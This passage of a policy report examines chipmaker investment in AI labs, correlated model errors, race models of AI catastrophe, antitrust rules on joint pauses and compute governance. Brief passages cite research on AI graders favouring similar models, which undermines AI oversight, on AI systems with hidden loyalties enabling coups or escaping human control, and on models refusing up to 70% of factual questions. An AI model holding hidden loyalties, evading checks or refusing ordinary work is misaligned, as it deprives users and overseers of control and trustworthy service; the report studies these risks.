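In September 2026, Nvidia also agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site where developers share open models, for $12.93 billion. More than 18 million people use the site to share over 3 million models, according to *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). The deal had not closed by 4 December. *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that shareholders would get about $11.9 billion and that up to $1 billion would go towards keeping employees. The US Justice Department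 is looking into whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026).

Hugging Face matters to the hardware lottery because its software libraries help determine how easily a new model runs on each kind of chip. Huang promised that users would not need Nvidia's chips and that the site would keep supporting other accelerators. Nvidia could keep that promise and still influence developers' choices, for example if its engineers made new models work well on Nvidia's chips months before they did so on others.

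Some of Nvidia's spending clearly adds variety. According to Huang, Nvidia has released more than 500 models and 250 datasets on Hugging Face. Anyone can modify them without paying for a large training run. Nvidia has also invested in labs with unusual aims, such as Safe Superintelligence and Noeri. These labs differ from others more in their aims than in their need for chips, since Safe Superintelligence also plans a large expansion of its computing.

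### How alike are the models' mistakes?

Accurate models will agree on many questions because they are right, so researchers check whether models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used two public collections of multiple-choice answers. One, from a Hugging Face leaderboard, covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, and the other, from Stanford's Helm project, 71 models and 14,042 questions.

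On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random guessing would have produced 33%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random guessing.

They then examined which pairs of models agreed most. On the Hugging Face data, pairs from the same company agreed 6.6 percentage points more often, and pairs with the same base architecture agreed 7.6 points more often. On Helm, which includes the best-known commercial models, accuracy mattered far more than company. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models, while sharing a company added 2.2 points.

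Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models using a measure that allows for chance. Its basic form is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two unrelated models that each get 90% of questions right would both be right on 81% and both be wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. If they matched on 91%, halfway from 82% to 100%, κ would be 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by accounting for each model's confidence. They compared each model only with similarly accurate models from other developers, and similarity still rose with accuracy.

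*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The correlations were 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Correlations between human forecasters are usually 0.1 to 0.3. If three forecasters are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by (1 + 2r)/3, where r is the correlation between their errors. Averaging three models with the average correlation of 0.77 therefore reduces the variance by only 15%, compared with 53% for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

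Models also give similar answers when many answers would be right. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers to that prompt, whereas 31% of people named oak first in an older survey, mainly of American students. In 18 of the 20 categories that Parikh could compare, the most common answer made up a larger share of models' answers than of people's.

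### How much of this is real?

Two models may fail together because a question is hard. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy and half are hard, and two unrelated models each answer 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones correctly. Each has an overall accuracy of 70%. From that figure alone, an analyst would expect them to be both right or both wrong on 58% of the questions. They will actually match on 66%, because both do worse on the hard questions.

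Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data from the same two sources as Kim and colleagues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Nikhil Garg worked on both papers. When they accounted for the difficulty of each question, most of the excess similarity shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative.

But their second experiment showed that this correction can hide real similarity. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models looked unrelated, although they probably shared designs and training data. As they added other companies' models, the similarity among OpenAI's models reappeared. If every model in a sample gets a question wrong, an analyst cannot tell whether the question is hard or the models share a fault. Jo and colleagues could not determine which explanation fit the Helm data. Goel and colleagues had found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests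 that difficulty is not the whole explanation.

The evidence from open-ended answers has also weakened. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined an influential claim that models' creative answers converge. The original study had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which naturally differ more. A stricter comparison still found an effect, but a smaller one. Parikh's results are less exposed to either objection, because "oak" is not the correct answer to a difficult question and the comparison uses exact words. But they show little about how models reason or how developers built them.

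### Data, fine-tuning or investors?

The best-supported explanations for the similarity between models concern how they are trained, not who owns the developers. Developers usually train a model first on a huge amount of text (pretraining) and then on example answers that show it how to respond (fine-tuning). Parikh tested saved versions of an open model, OLMo 3.1, from each stage. He measured how unusual their answers were in bits, where each extra bit means that the answers are half as likely among the other models. The score fell from 5.88 to 2.44 with fine-tuning and then barely moved in later stages. But even before fine-tuning, the model ranked the most common of the other models' top few answers first in 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance.

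Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, also trace the similarity to pretraining. They added a few metaphors to about 950 fine-tuning examples and then asked the model for new metaphors. After one example of a comparison the model already favoured, such as time as a river, that comparison appeared in 48% to 92% of its answers. One example comparing time to a sandwich had no such effect, and the model adopted that comparison only after five to seven copies. Developers that pretrain on much the same public text would therefore tend to produce similar models, even with different investors and separate fine-tuning.

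Companies can also become alike by hiring one another's staff or by training a model on another model's outputs, which is called distillation. Models can also be similar with no publicly stated link between them. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the start-up Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong.

A few comparisons suggest that investors matter less than training choices. Chinese labs, which receive little money from American chipmakers, averaged 1.59 bits in Parikh's census, close to the 1.54 for leading American labs. Two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, differed by 0.57 bits despite having the same investors. Two DeepSeek models descended from the same base scored 1.61 and 3.23, so later training alone produced a large difference. In the forecasting study, the least similar pair was Claude and Gemini, although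 Google owns part of Anthropic.

These comparisons are crude. Chinese developers have also used Nvidia's chips and may have trained on American models' outputs, and the forecasting study had only three pairs. Ownership could still make systems more similar through the access that comes with it. For example, the partnership would have made distillation possible for the cloud company that, according to the FTC, planned to train on its partner's model outputs.

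No study has isolated the effect of a shared investor. The main analysis by Kim and colleagues covers company, architecture, size and accuracy, but not investors or the chips used in training. Adding those would be a useful start, but there are too few frontier developers to draw firm conclusions. Epoch AI listed twelve developers with models trained using more than 10^25 operations. These form 66 pairs, and Nvidia has invested in both developers in only ten of those pairs. Several of the models came out before Nvidia invested in their developers.

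A better study would measure how similar a developer's mistakes were to those of Nvidia's other portfolio companies before and after Nvidia invested, allowing for question difficulty, accuracy and release date. It would then compare the change with the change among developers that received no chipmaker money in the same period. If similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.16 for the developers Nvidia funded and from 0.10 to 0.14 for the others, the estimated effect of the investment would be 0.02. Nvidia might have chosen labs that were already becoming more conventional, so researchers would need to check that similarity had been changing at about the same rate in both groups before Nvidia invested.

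Even this would miss the ideas that the hardware lottery keeps developers from building into any model. Researchers would also have to track what each lab's staff worked on, for instance the share of projects using methods that run badly on current accelerators. Labs publish less of their research than they used to, so this would probably require their cooperation.

### Do chipmaker-backed developers have different safety policies?

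Most leading developers publish a policy on dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The first versions are the most useful to compare, because the companies had different backers when they wrote them.

| Developer | First policy | Chipmakers that had invested | Main dangers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Google | Catastrophic misuse, including weapons; autonomous behaviour |
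| OpenAI | December 2023 | Microsoft | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear threats; persuasion; autonomous behaviour |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | None (Google owns it) | Biological threats; cyberattacks; autonomous behaviour; automated AI research |
| Meta | February 2025 | None | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological threats |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | Nvidia, AMD | Weapons and cyberattacks; loss of human control |

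The policies have much the same structure. Each company named abilities it considered dangerous, said how it would test for them, and promised stronger safeguards if a model had them. Meta, which has no chipmaker investor, covered the fewest dangers in its policy, but one company is not enough to show a pattern.

Regulation and imitation explain the resemblance between developers' safety policies better than shared ownership does. Anthropic and OpenAI had no large chipmaker investor in common when they wrote their first policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Meta and xAI, promised governments they would publish such policies, and Meta and xAI published theirs in February 2025.

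Investors are more likely to influence developers through shared tests. On 1 December 2026 Nvidia presented Model Risk Bench, a set of safety tests it built with Microsoft, according to Techkoll's *Nvidia presenterar modellfamiljen Nemotron 4 och en testsvit för modellrisker* (2026). Both companies own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. A good set of shared tests would help smaller labs that cannot afford to write their own, but developers that relied on it alone would all miss the same problems.

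Using one AI model to check another creates a similar problem. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade answers from 39 others, and the graders gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after accounting for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% for a more accurate model from Meta. The study tested grading on knowledge questions, not safety. If the same bias applies to safety checks, a Nemotron Coalition member that used the shared base model to check a system built on it would probably overrate that system.

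## Would fewer or more closely tied developers make AI safer?

A developer that expects a rival to release a better model soon has a reason to cut its safety testing short. The case for fewer developers, or for developers with shared owners, starts from this incentive. Supporters argue that developers give up some safety to win the large prize for reaching powerful AI first, and that they give up more when they have more rivals. They also argue that a few developers can agree to slow down more easily than many can, and that every developer is another place where someone could build a dangerous model by accident or steal one.

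The argument against having fewer or more closely tied developers concerns the dangers of a few people controlling a general technology, most users depending on the same few models, and nobody outside a developer being able to check its work.

Developers can become more closely tied without becoming fewer. A merger leaves one fewer management team to decide how much to test. If a chipmaker buys non-voting shares in three developers, three teams still make that decision, so the investment affects safety only by changing what those teams want or can afford.

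### A race with numbers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) capture the first two steps in a simple mathematical model in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI, which works with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

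A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill counts for more than cutting corners.

Take three teams with μ = 2 and e = 1, none of which knows any team's capability, including its own. Suppose one team cuts its safety by 0.01. Its chance of winning rises by 0.01/μ, or half a percentage point, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. But the team already had one chance in three of winning, and in that case the cut adds 0.01 to the chance of disaster. It stops cutting when the gain equals the loss:

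s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n).

Here s is two-thirds, and the chance of disaster is about 33%. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 60%. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so it bears less of the danger it adds, while its gain from cutting safety stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

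| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Removing teams lowers the risk in every column, but halving the enmity among five teams lowers it more than removing two of them. This result is the best argument in the model for shared ownership, because a team whose owners also profit from a rival's success has less to lose if the rival wins.

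Adding teams can also lower the risk. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams cut safety much, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

### What later models change

In this model, even the smallest lead guarantees winning the race. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, considers two teams for whom a small lead only improves the odds. The race is then often safer when both teams know each other's capability than when each knows only its own, because teams that find they are far apart compete less. The race is more dangerous when the loser's system can also do harm, which is closer to the present industry, where the developers in second and third place also release their models.

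In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work as well as people. If the same total is spread over more firms, more of it goes on speed and the risk rises. Extra money for each firm always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they can afford safety as well as speed. Past a critical number of firms, it makes AGI more dangerous. Firms then race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda explained in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

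Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses a scenario borrowed from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In it, three labs racing at full speed take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that beats top experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. If a common rule set all three labs' research effort to maximise their joint payoff, the same progress would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%. The risk is 53% with two racing labs and 81% with four or five.

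These figures follow from the scenario and are not estimates of the real risk. Gan also set the strength of the contest so that labs would race at the assumed speed. A common rule still cuts the risk to about 4% when it starts at 25% instead of 75%. The finding that a common rule lowers the risk is therefore more reliable than the size of the reduction, but it depends on safety researchers learning something useful in the extra months. If they learned nothing, slowing down would only expose people to a dangerous system for longer.

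Similarity between developers also affects safety. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a system now or test it first. A firm gains from releasing early mainly by taking customers from a rival whose system is also safe. If each system has an 80% chance of being safe and their flaws are unrelated, both are safe 64% of the time. If they share every flaw, both are safe 80% of the time, so an early release is more tempting. Developers that build similar systems are therefore more likely to release them before testing.

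Choi and colleagues also found the opposite problem. When testing is imprecise, a firm may learn more by watching a similar rival's product, so each may wait for the other to release first.

### Agreeing to slow down

None of this requires a merger, because Gan's common rule keeps the three labs separate and sets the speed that would maximise their joint payoff. But it is hard to get the labs to follow the rule. If one lab slowed to that speed alone, the other two would cut research only from 50% to 35% of their computing, and the risk would fall from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds all three.

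At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but added that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) tried to explain why in *Racing to Ruin*. In their model, once the risk is high enough, each of two firms wants to stop if the other does. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. If the news travels slowly, or if each firm doubts that its rival would ever stop, racing forever can become self-enforcing.

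A second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models firms that can slow down and speed up again. They race when the danger is low, but when it is high they keep pace with safety research without any government making them. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on the firms' expectations. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide models they have built but not released.

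These results weaken the third step of the case for fewer developers. The argument in *Racing to Ruin* that firms stop in time works for any number of firms, provided each immediately sees what the others do. Firms' ability to observe one another seems to matter more than their number, although a small group is easier to watch. The results also differ from Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge is dangerous. Knowing how strong a rival is can make a close race fiercer, but knowing that the rival has stopped makes it safer for a firm to stop too.

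The fourth step is about physical security. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argued that frontier AI can be governed because it needs huge, visible data centres that only five to ten companies can afford. He proposed that the United States and its allies eventually move frontier training into a joint project with strict security. At the time, no company met the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level likely to stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee.

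If each developer had a 5% chance a year of losing a model to thieves, and the thefts were independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 23% with five developers and 10% with two. The two would be more valuable targets, though, and could face more attacks. Shared investors don't reduce the number of targets, and developers that rent from the same investor's cloud may be open to the same break-in. Cutting the number of American developers would have little effect on the open-weight models that Chinese developers release.

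### Where a shared investor fits

Shared ownership of the leading developers goes well beyond chipmakers. WIRED's *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides* (2026) counted about 90 venture firms and money managers with stakes in both companies, making up about 42% of OpenAI's investors and a third of Anthropic's. If shared ownership alone made developers race less, OpenAI and Anthropic would be among the first to do so.

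Gan's model helps to show how much influence such owners would need. In the model, a racing lab accepts another month's delay only if it would improve the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 8.25%. Of that, 0.25% is the ordinary cost of waiting for profits, 0.5% is there because each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5% is the value of the better odds in the race that the lab would give up by waiting. A single owner of all three labs would need an improvement of only 0.25%.

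Now suppose each lab gave its rivals' payoffs a weight λ, the measure that economists used for airlines with shared owners. The required improvement, in per cent, becomes

(0.75 + 7.5 × (1 − λ)) / (1 + 2λ).

A weight of 0.1 lowers it to 6.25%. A weight of 0.5 lowers it to 2.25%, which by Gan's figures would bring the chance of catastrophe below 33%. Partial ownership could therefore reduce the risk a great deal if the owners had a say. But the chipmakers' non-voting shares add nothing to λ, so they don't change the labs' incentives.

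An investor with equal stakes in every lab gains nothing when one lab beats another. Nvidia comes closest to this position. Google's stakes are unequal because it owns all of Gemini but only part of Anthropic.

Indifference to the winner doesn't make a chipmaker want a slower race, since it earns more when all the labs buy more chips. Slowing down pays only if

p × W > C,

where p is the reduction in the chance of disaster, W is what the chipmaker would lose in one, and C is the profit on the chips it would no longer sell. Suppose C is $70 billion, about what Nvidia would lose if its sales fell by a fifth for a year. Nvidia's shareholdings are worth about $110 billion. If they were all it could lose, the slowdown would have to cut the risk by 64 percentage points. If a disaster would also destroy a chip business worth, say, $3.5 trillion, 2 points would be enough.

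A chipmaker's main reason to want a slower race is therefore to protect its own business, and it would have that reason even if it owned no shares in developers. It may also lose less from a slowdown than this calculation assumes, at least at first, because a lab that uses less computing for research can use the chips to serve customers. But W includes only the chipmaker's losses, so a disaster that killed thousands of people but left demand for chips intact would add little to it.

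A common investor makes a race less intense when it has real influence over the labs and p × W exceeds C. It makes the race more intense when its money brings in more teams or pushes a crowded field to go faster, and it can't or won't restrain them. The present deals fit the second case better. Nvidia funds many labs and has no known power to slow any of them, and revenue targets like those Google set for Anthropic discourage delay.

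Funding labs that are behind could make AI either less safe or safer. In the version of the Armstrong model where every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, an investor that helps the second team narrow the gap from 0.6 to 0.3 halves the leader's safety. But teams that are far behind may be reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were losing a simulated race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. Nobody has measured which effect is larger among real developers.

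### Why more developers might be safer

Seizing power over a country has always required soldiers, officials and engineers to cooperate, and enough of them could stop it by refusing. In a 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that advanced AI could do much of these people's work, so a small group would need far fewer people to cooperate. They worried about AI systems loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties that testers miss, and a few people having sole access to the most dangerous abilities. Several developers with comparable systems are a check on this, because they can help others defend themselves, expose what a rival's model does, and give customers and governments an alternative.

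A supporter of fewer developers can reply that every additional developer gives another group of managers the same temptation, and that law is the better check. That is fair where the law is strong, but less convincing for a technology that changes faster than legislators act. A government that relies on one company for its AI is also badly placed to regulate that company.

Shared non-voting investors don't bring the developers under one command, though one that also supplies their computing could press several of them at once.

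For several laboratories to provide a strong check on AI, they must differ from one another, and developers' safety policies already look much alike. Suppose each laboratory's safety test misses a certain danger 20% of the time. If three laboratories test the same model independently, all three miss the danger 0.8% of the time. But if half of each laboratory's misses come from a flaw that all three tests share, all three miss it about 10% of the time, so the second and third tests only halve the risk.

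Competition may also weaken the checks it is supposed to provide. Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monoliths*, argue that frontier companies have an incentive to test too little and under-report risks so that they can release sooner. This criticism applies to any group of companies rushing to release models, whatever its size. The researchers propose more variety, with independent "judge" models assessing thousands of specialised models and software sending each question to the most suitable one. Several of the researchers work for Martian, which sells such software.

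In a concentrated industry, each mistake also affects more users. If every developer has an independent 10% chance of releasing a model with a serious hidden fault, and two developers each serve half the market, there is a 19% chance that at least half of all users are affected. With five equal developers, that chance is under 1%. Hospitals and banks could then switch to a model that still worked. Choi and colleagues describe the same danger of simultaneous disruption when whole sectors rely on a few systems.

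The same numbers can also support having fewer developers, because the chance that at least one releases a faulty model is 41% with five developers and 19% with two. Fewer developers are safer if one bad model can cause a catastrophe alone, for instance by escaping human control or helping someone to make a biological weapon, but more are safer if the worst harm comes from many systems failing together or from one company having no comparable rival. Much of the disagreement over concentration is about which kind of disaster is more likely.

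Variety in safety research matters in both cases, since nobody knows which methods will work on much stronger models. A merged developer could fund several methods, and might afford more than five small ones could, but one group of managers would choose which to drop.

### What developers have done together

Developers have cooperated on safety without merging. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit whose members it lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum has a fund for independent safety research. In March 2025 it announced an agreement to share information between members, but it has published few details of how the sharing works.

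In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models, each using its own internal tests. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more of them but made more mistakes. A single developer could not have made this comparison. The main limit, as Felstead notes, is that each company tested only models the other had already released.

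There is little sign that shared investors caused any of this. When OpenAI and Anthropic ran their tests, they had no large chipmaker investor in common. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon did not own shares in both until later. Three of the Forum's members own parts of two others, but they also build models themselves, and Meta joined without any such tie. The closest thing to an investor's initiative is the set of safety tests that Nvidia and Microsoft presented in December 2026, which is too new to judge.

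Calls to slow down also came from developers with different owners. In September 2026 Amodei proposed "pacing the frontier", or slowing development so that safety research can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh write that Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the American government to back an international effort on the tools that pacing would require. But Gan points out that the accord six companies signed with the White House that month sets no limit on the speed of development.

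Developers could also tie themselves together by forming a mutual insurance company, an idea from an expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists. The members would own the insurer, set minimum standards through it and police one another. They would have a financial reason to do so, because one member's accident would cost them all. Unlike a chipmaker that invests in developers, the insurer would not earn more when they bought more chips.

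### Which agreements the law allows

Under American competition law, developers would face little legal difficulty in testing models together but a great deal in agreeing to delay new ones. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds outright, including agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, and an agreement to delay new models looks like a restriction of output. Courts judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

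Felstead applied these rules to a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the proposal, if a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, other developers also pause similar work. Alaga and Schuett described four versions.

| Version | Legal risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause | Considerable, because a court could condemn it outright |
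| Each developer hires the same auditor and promises to pause when the auditor reports a failure at any of them | Unclear, though an independent auditor with objective tests helps the case for the rule of reason |
| A law or regulator requires the pause | None |

In its charter, OpenAI promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI could decide on its own to stop competing, but it would probably need the rival's consent to assist, and doing both might amount to an unlawful agreement.

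Sharing safety findings can also create antitrust risk if the information includes prices or release dates. Going through a shared investor wouldn't remove that risk, because American courts have held competitors liable for agreements they reached through a common business partner. A chipmaker that told one developer when another planned to release its model, so that both could wait, would expose all three companies to it.

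Felstead thinks that most joint testing and incident reporting would survive a court challenge, and that uncertainty about the law does more harm than the law itself. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance in 2024. That December, the two federal competition agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, which dated from 2000. These would have helped only a little. They presumed cooperation lawful if the partners had no more than 20% of the market, or if at least three other independent research efforts could take the place of theirs, and a group of leading AI developers would struggle to meet either test.

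New guidelines could explicitly protect joint safety research. A developer can also ask the Justice Department in advance how it would treat a particular plan. Congress could go further by copying a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaching competition law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for frontier AI risks.

Another law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, applies the rule of reason to joint research. If the partners notify the government, the act can also limit a successful plaintiff to actual rather than triple damages. It doesn't cover agreements to restrict output, so Felstead proposes a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a specific danger, have a time limit and remain open to review.

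The limits exist because a pause can also protect the companies that agree to it. If the leading developers stopped for a year, they would keep their customers while newcomers lost the chance to overtake them. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics raised this objection to the 2026 proposals for government intervention. A chipmaker with shares in the leaders would benefit too, which is a reason for someone other than the developers or their investors to decide when a pause begins and ends.

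## Could chipmakers help to oversee the developers they fund?

An authority that wanted to enforce a pause in AI development, or just know who was training a very large model, would need facts that chip suppliers already have. Chipmakers know who bought their accelerators, and cloud companies also know how heavily each customer uses them. Supporters of compute governance, which means overseeing AI through the computing power it uses, want suppliers to give these facts to governments or use them to refuse unsafe customers.

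Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives three reasons why computing power is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Outsiders can detect large training runs, which need big buildings and a lot of electricity. Suppliers can refuse to sell chips, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm. Officials can base rules on the number of operations, as the EU does by placing extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25. There are also few companies to watch. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three manufacturers worldwide, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59.

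### What suppliers could do

Belfield proposes letting companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept safety regulation, including a risk assessment before each frontier training run. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, only countries with certified regulation could import the best chips. Auditors could also send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that failed to answer in time might be in use for an undeclared training run.

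Proposals from 2025 gave suppliers more specific jobs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) borrows "know your customer" checks from banking. Cloud companies would verify each customer's identity, ask what it planned to build, confirm that it followed safety rules and keep logs under its name. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have governments collect several years of sales records from chipmakers and distributors, because even a secret state project has probably bought its chips through traceable channels. Under *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors would find the world's AI chips, rule out sites too small for a large training run and check the rest. This could miss a large run split across many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each.

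In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) looked for checks that could start within about a year. One is to make an owner send a randomly chosen chip to a nearby American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. Another uses response times to locate a chip. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip replies using its own cryptographic key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. A chip smuggled from Singapore to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres, would need at least 38 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore.

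Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Nvidia earns $12.5 million in gross profit about every 20 minutes. But the method can't find a chip that is still in a warehouse, and an attacker who took over a server could fake the timings. Physical inspections can also fail. Prosecutors alleged in a 2026 indictment that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro had shown inspectors dummy servers with copied serial numbers after shipping the real ones to China.

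Ansari rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. The table gives the ones that depend most on suppliers.

| Task | Who would do it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Track customers' computing use through billing records | Cloud companies | Available now |
| Check customers' identity and purpose | Cloud companies | Near-term |
| Keep a registry of chips and their owners | Chipmakers and governments | Near-term |
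| Check chips' location by software | Chipmakers | Near-term |
| Count operations on the chip itself | Chipmakers | Needs research |
| Require a licence for large runs, or switch chips off remotely | Chipmakers and governments | Needs research |

Circuits that count operations would take up little space on a chip. One design uses 10,000 security blocks of fewer than 40,000 transistors each, together 0.5% of the transistors on an H100. Making the blocks hard to tamper with is much more difficult. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and four more years to reach wide use, so a project that began in 2027 would reach wide use between 2032 and 2035.

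Google, Amazon and Microsoft can do the oversight tasks that are ready now, because they run the computers. Nvidia and AMD often sell to a cloud company, server builder or distributor and then no longer know where the chips are. Under American export law, they are responsible for what happens after a resale only if they know that the reseller plans to divert the chips, although they may not deliberately avoid finding out.

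Even a cloud company sees only part of what a large developer does. If Anthropic spread a run of 4 × 10^25 operations equally over five suppliers, each would see 8 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold. A government would have to collect and add up all five reports. Even then, it would learn only who could have trained a large model, not how well the developer had tested it.

### What a shareholding adds

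Chipmakers can report or refuse a developer's orders without owning shares in it. Shares could also give them influence over the managers who decide how long to test a model, but chipmakers have few of the tools that investors normally use to influence managers.

| Tool | How it could help safety | What chipmakers have |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | Elect directors who would insist on testing | No ordinary votes at Anthropic; Microsoft's stake in OpenAI does not give it control of the board |
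| Board seat | See test results and question managers before a release | None at OpenAI or Anthropic; Microsoft gave up its observer seat in 2024 |
| Information rights | Receive regular reports on tests and accidents | At least one cloud company got notice of important decisions, and one got weekly revenue trends |
| Funding conditions | Pay only after a satisfactory audit | Conditions tied to revenue, computing capacity or chip deliveries |
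| Lawsuit | Sue directors who neglect the company's public purpose | Open in principle to holders of non-voting shares |

Anthropic and the business arm of OpenAI are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Investors who own at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth at a listed company, can sue directors who fail to do so. Every chipmaker that bought Anthropic shares in November 2026 owns enough to sue. But the threat of a lawsuit is weak, because Delaware law protects directors who made an informed decision without a personal interest in it.

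Chipmakers could do more to oversee developers through the conditions they attach to funding. The conditions that companies have made public are commercial, but Anthropic blacked out parts of its contracts, so outsiders can't rule out a safety condition.

Such a condition would be easy to write. The interest rate on Broadcom's loan to Anthropic already rises by four percentage points during a breach. If the contract counted a missed safety audit as a breach and Anthropic had borrowed the full $42 billion, the extra interest would cost it about $1.7 billion a year. Banks already lend on similar terms for environmental goals. In 2017, a group of banks gave the Dutch company Philips a €1 billion credit line with an interest rate that depended on its sustainability rating.

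The condition would matter only to a developer that needed the money, and Anthropic no longer does. A small lab that relied on Nvidia for much of its funding would probably have to accept the condition, but small labs are usually further from developing the most dangerous capabilities.

### Would a chipmaker slow down its own customer?

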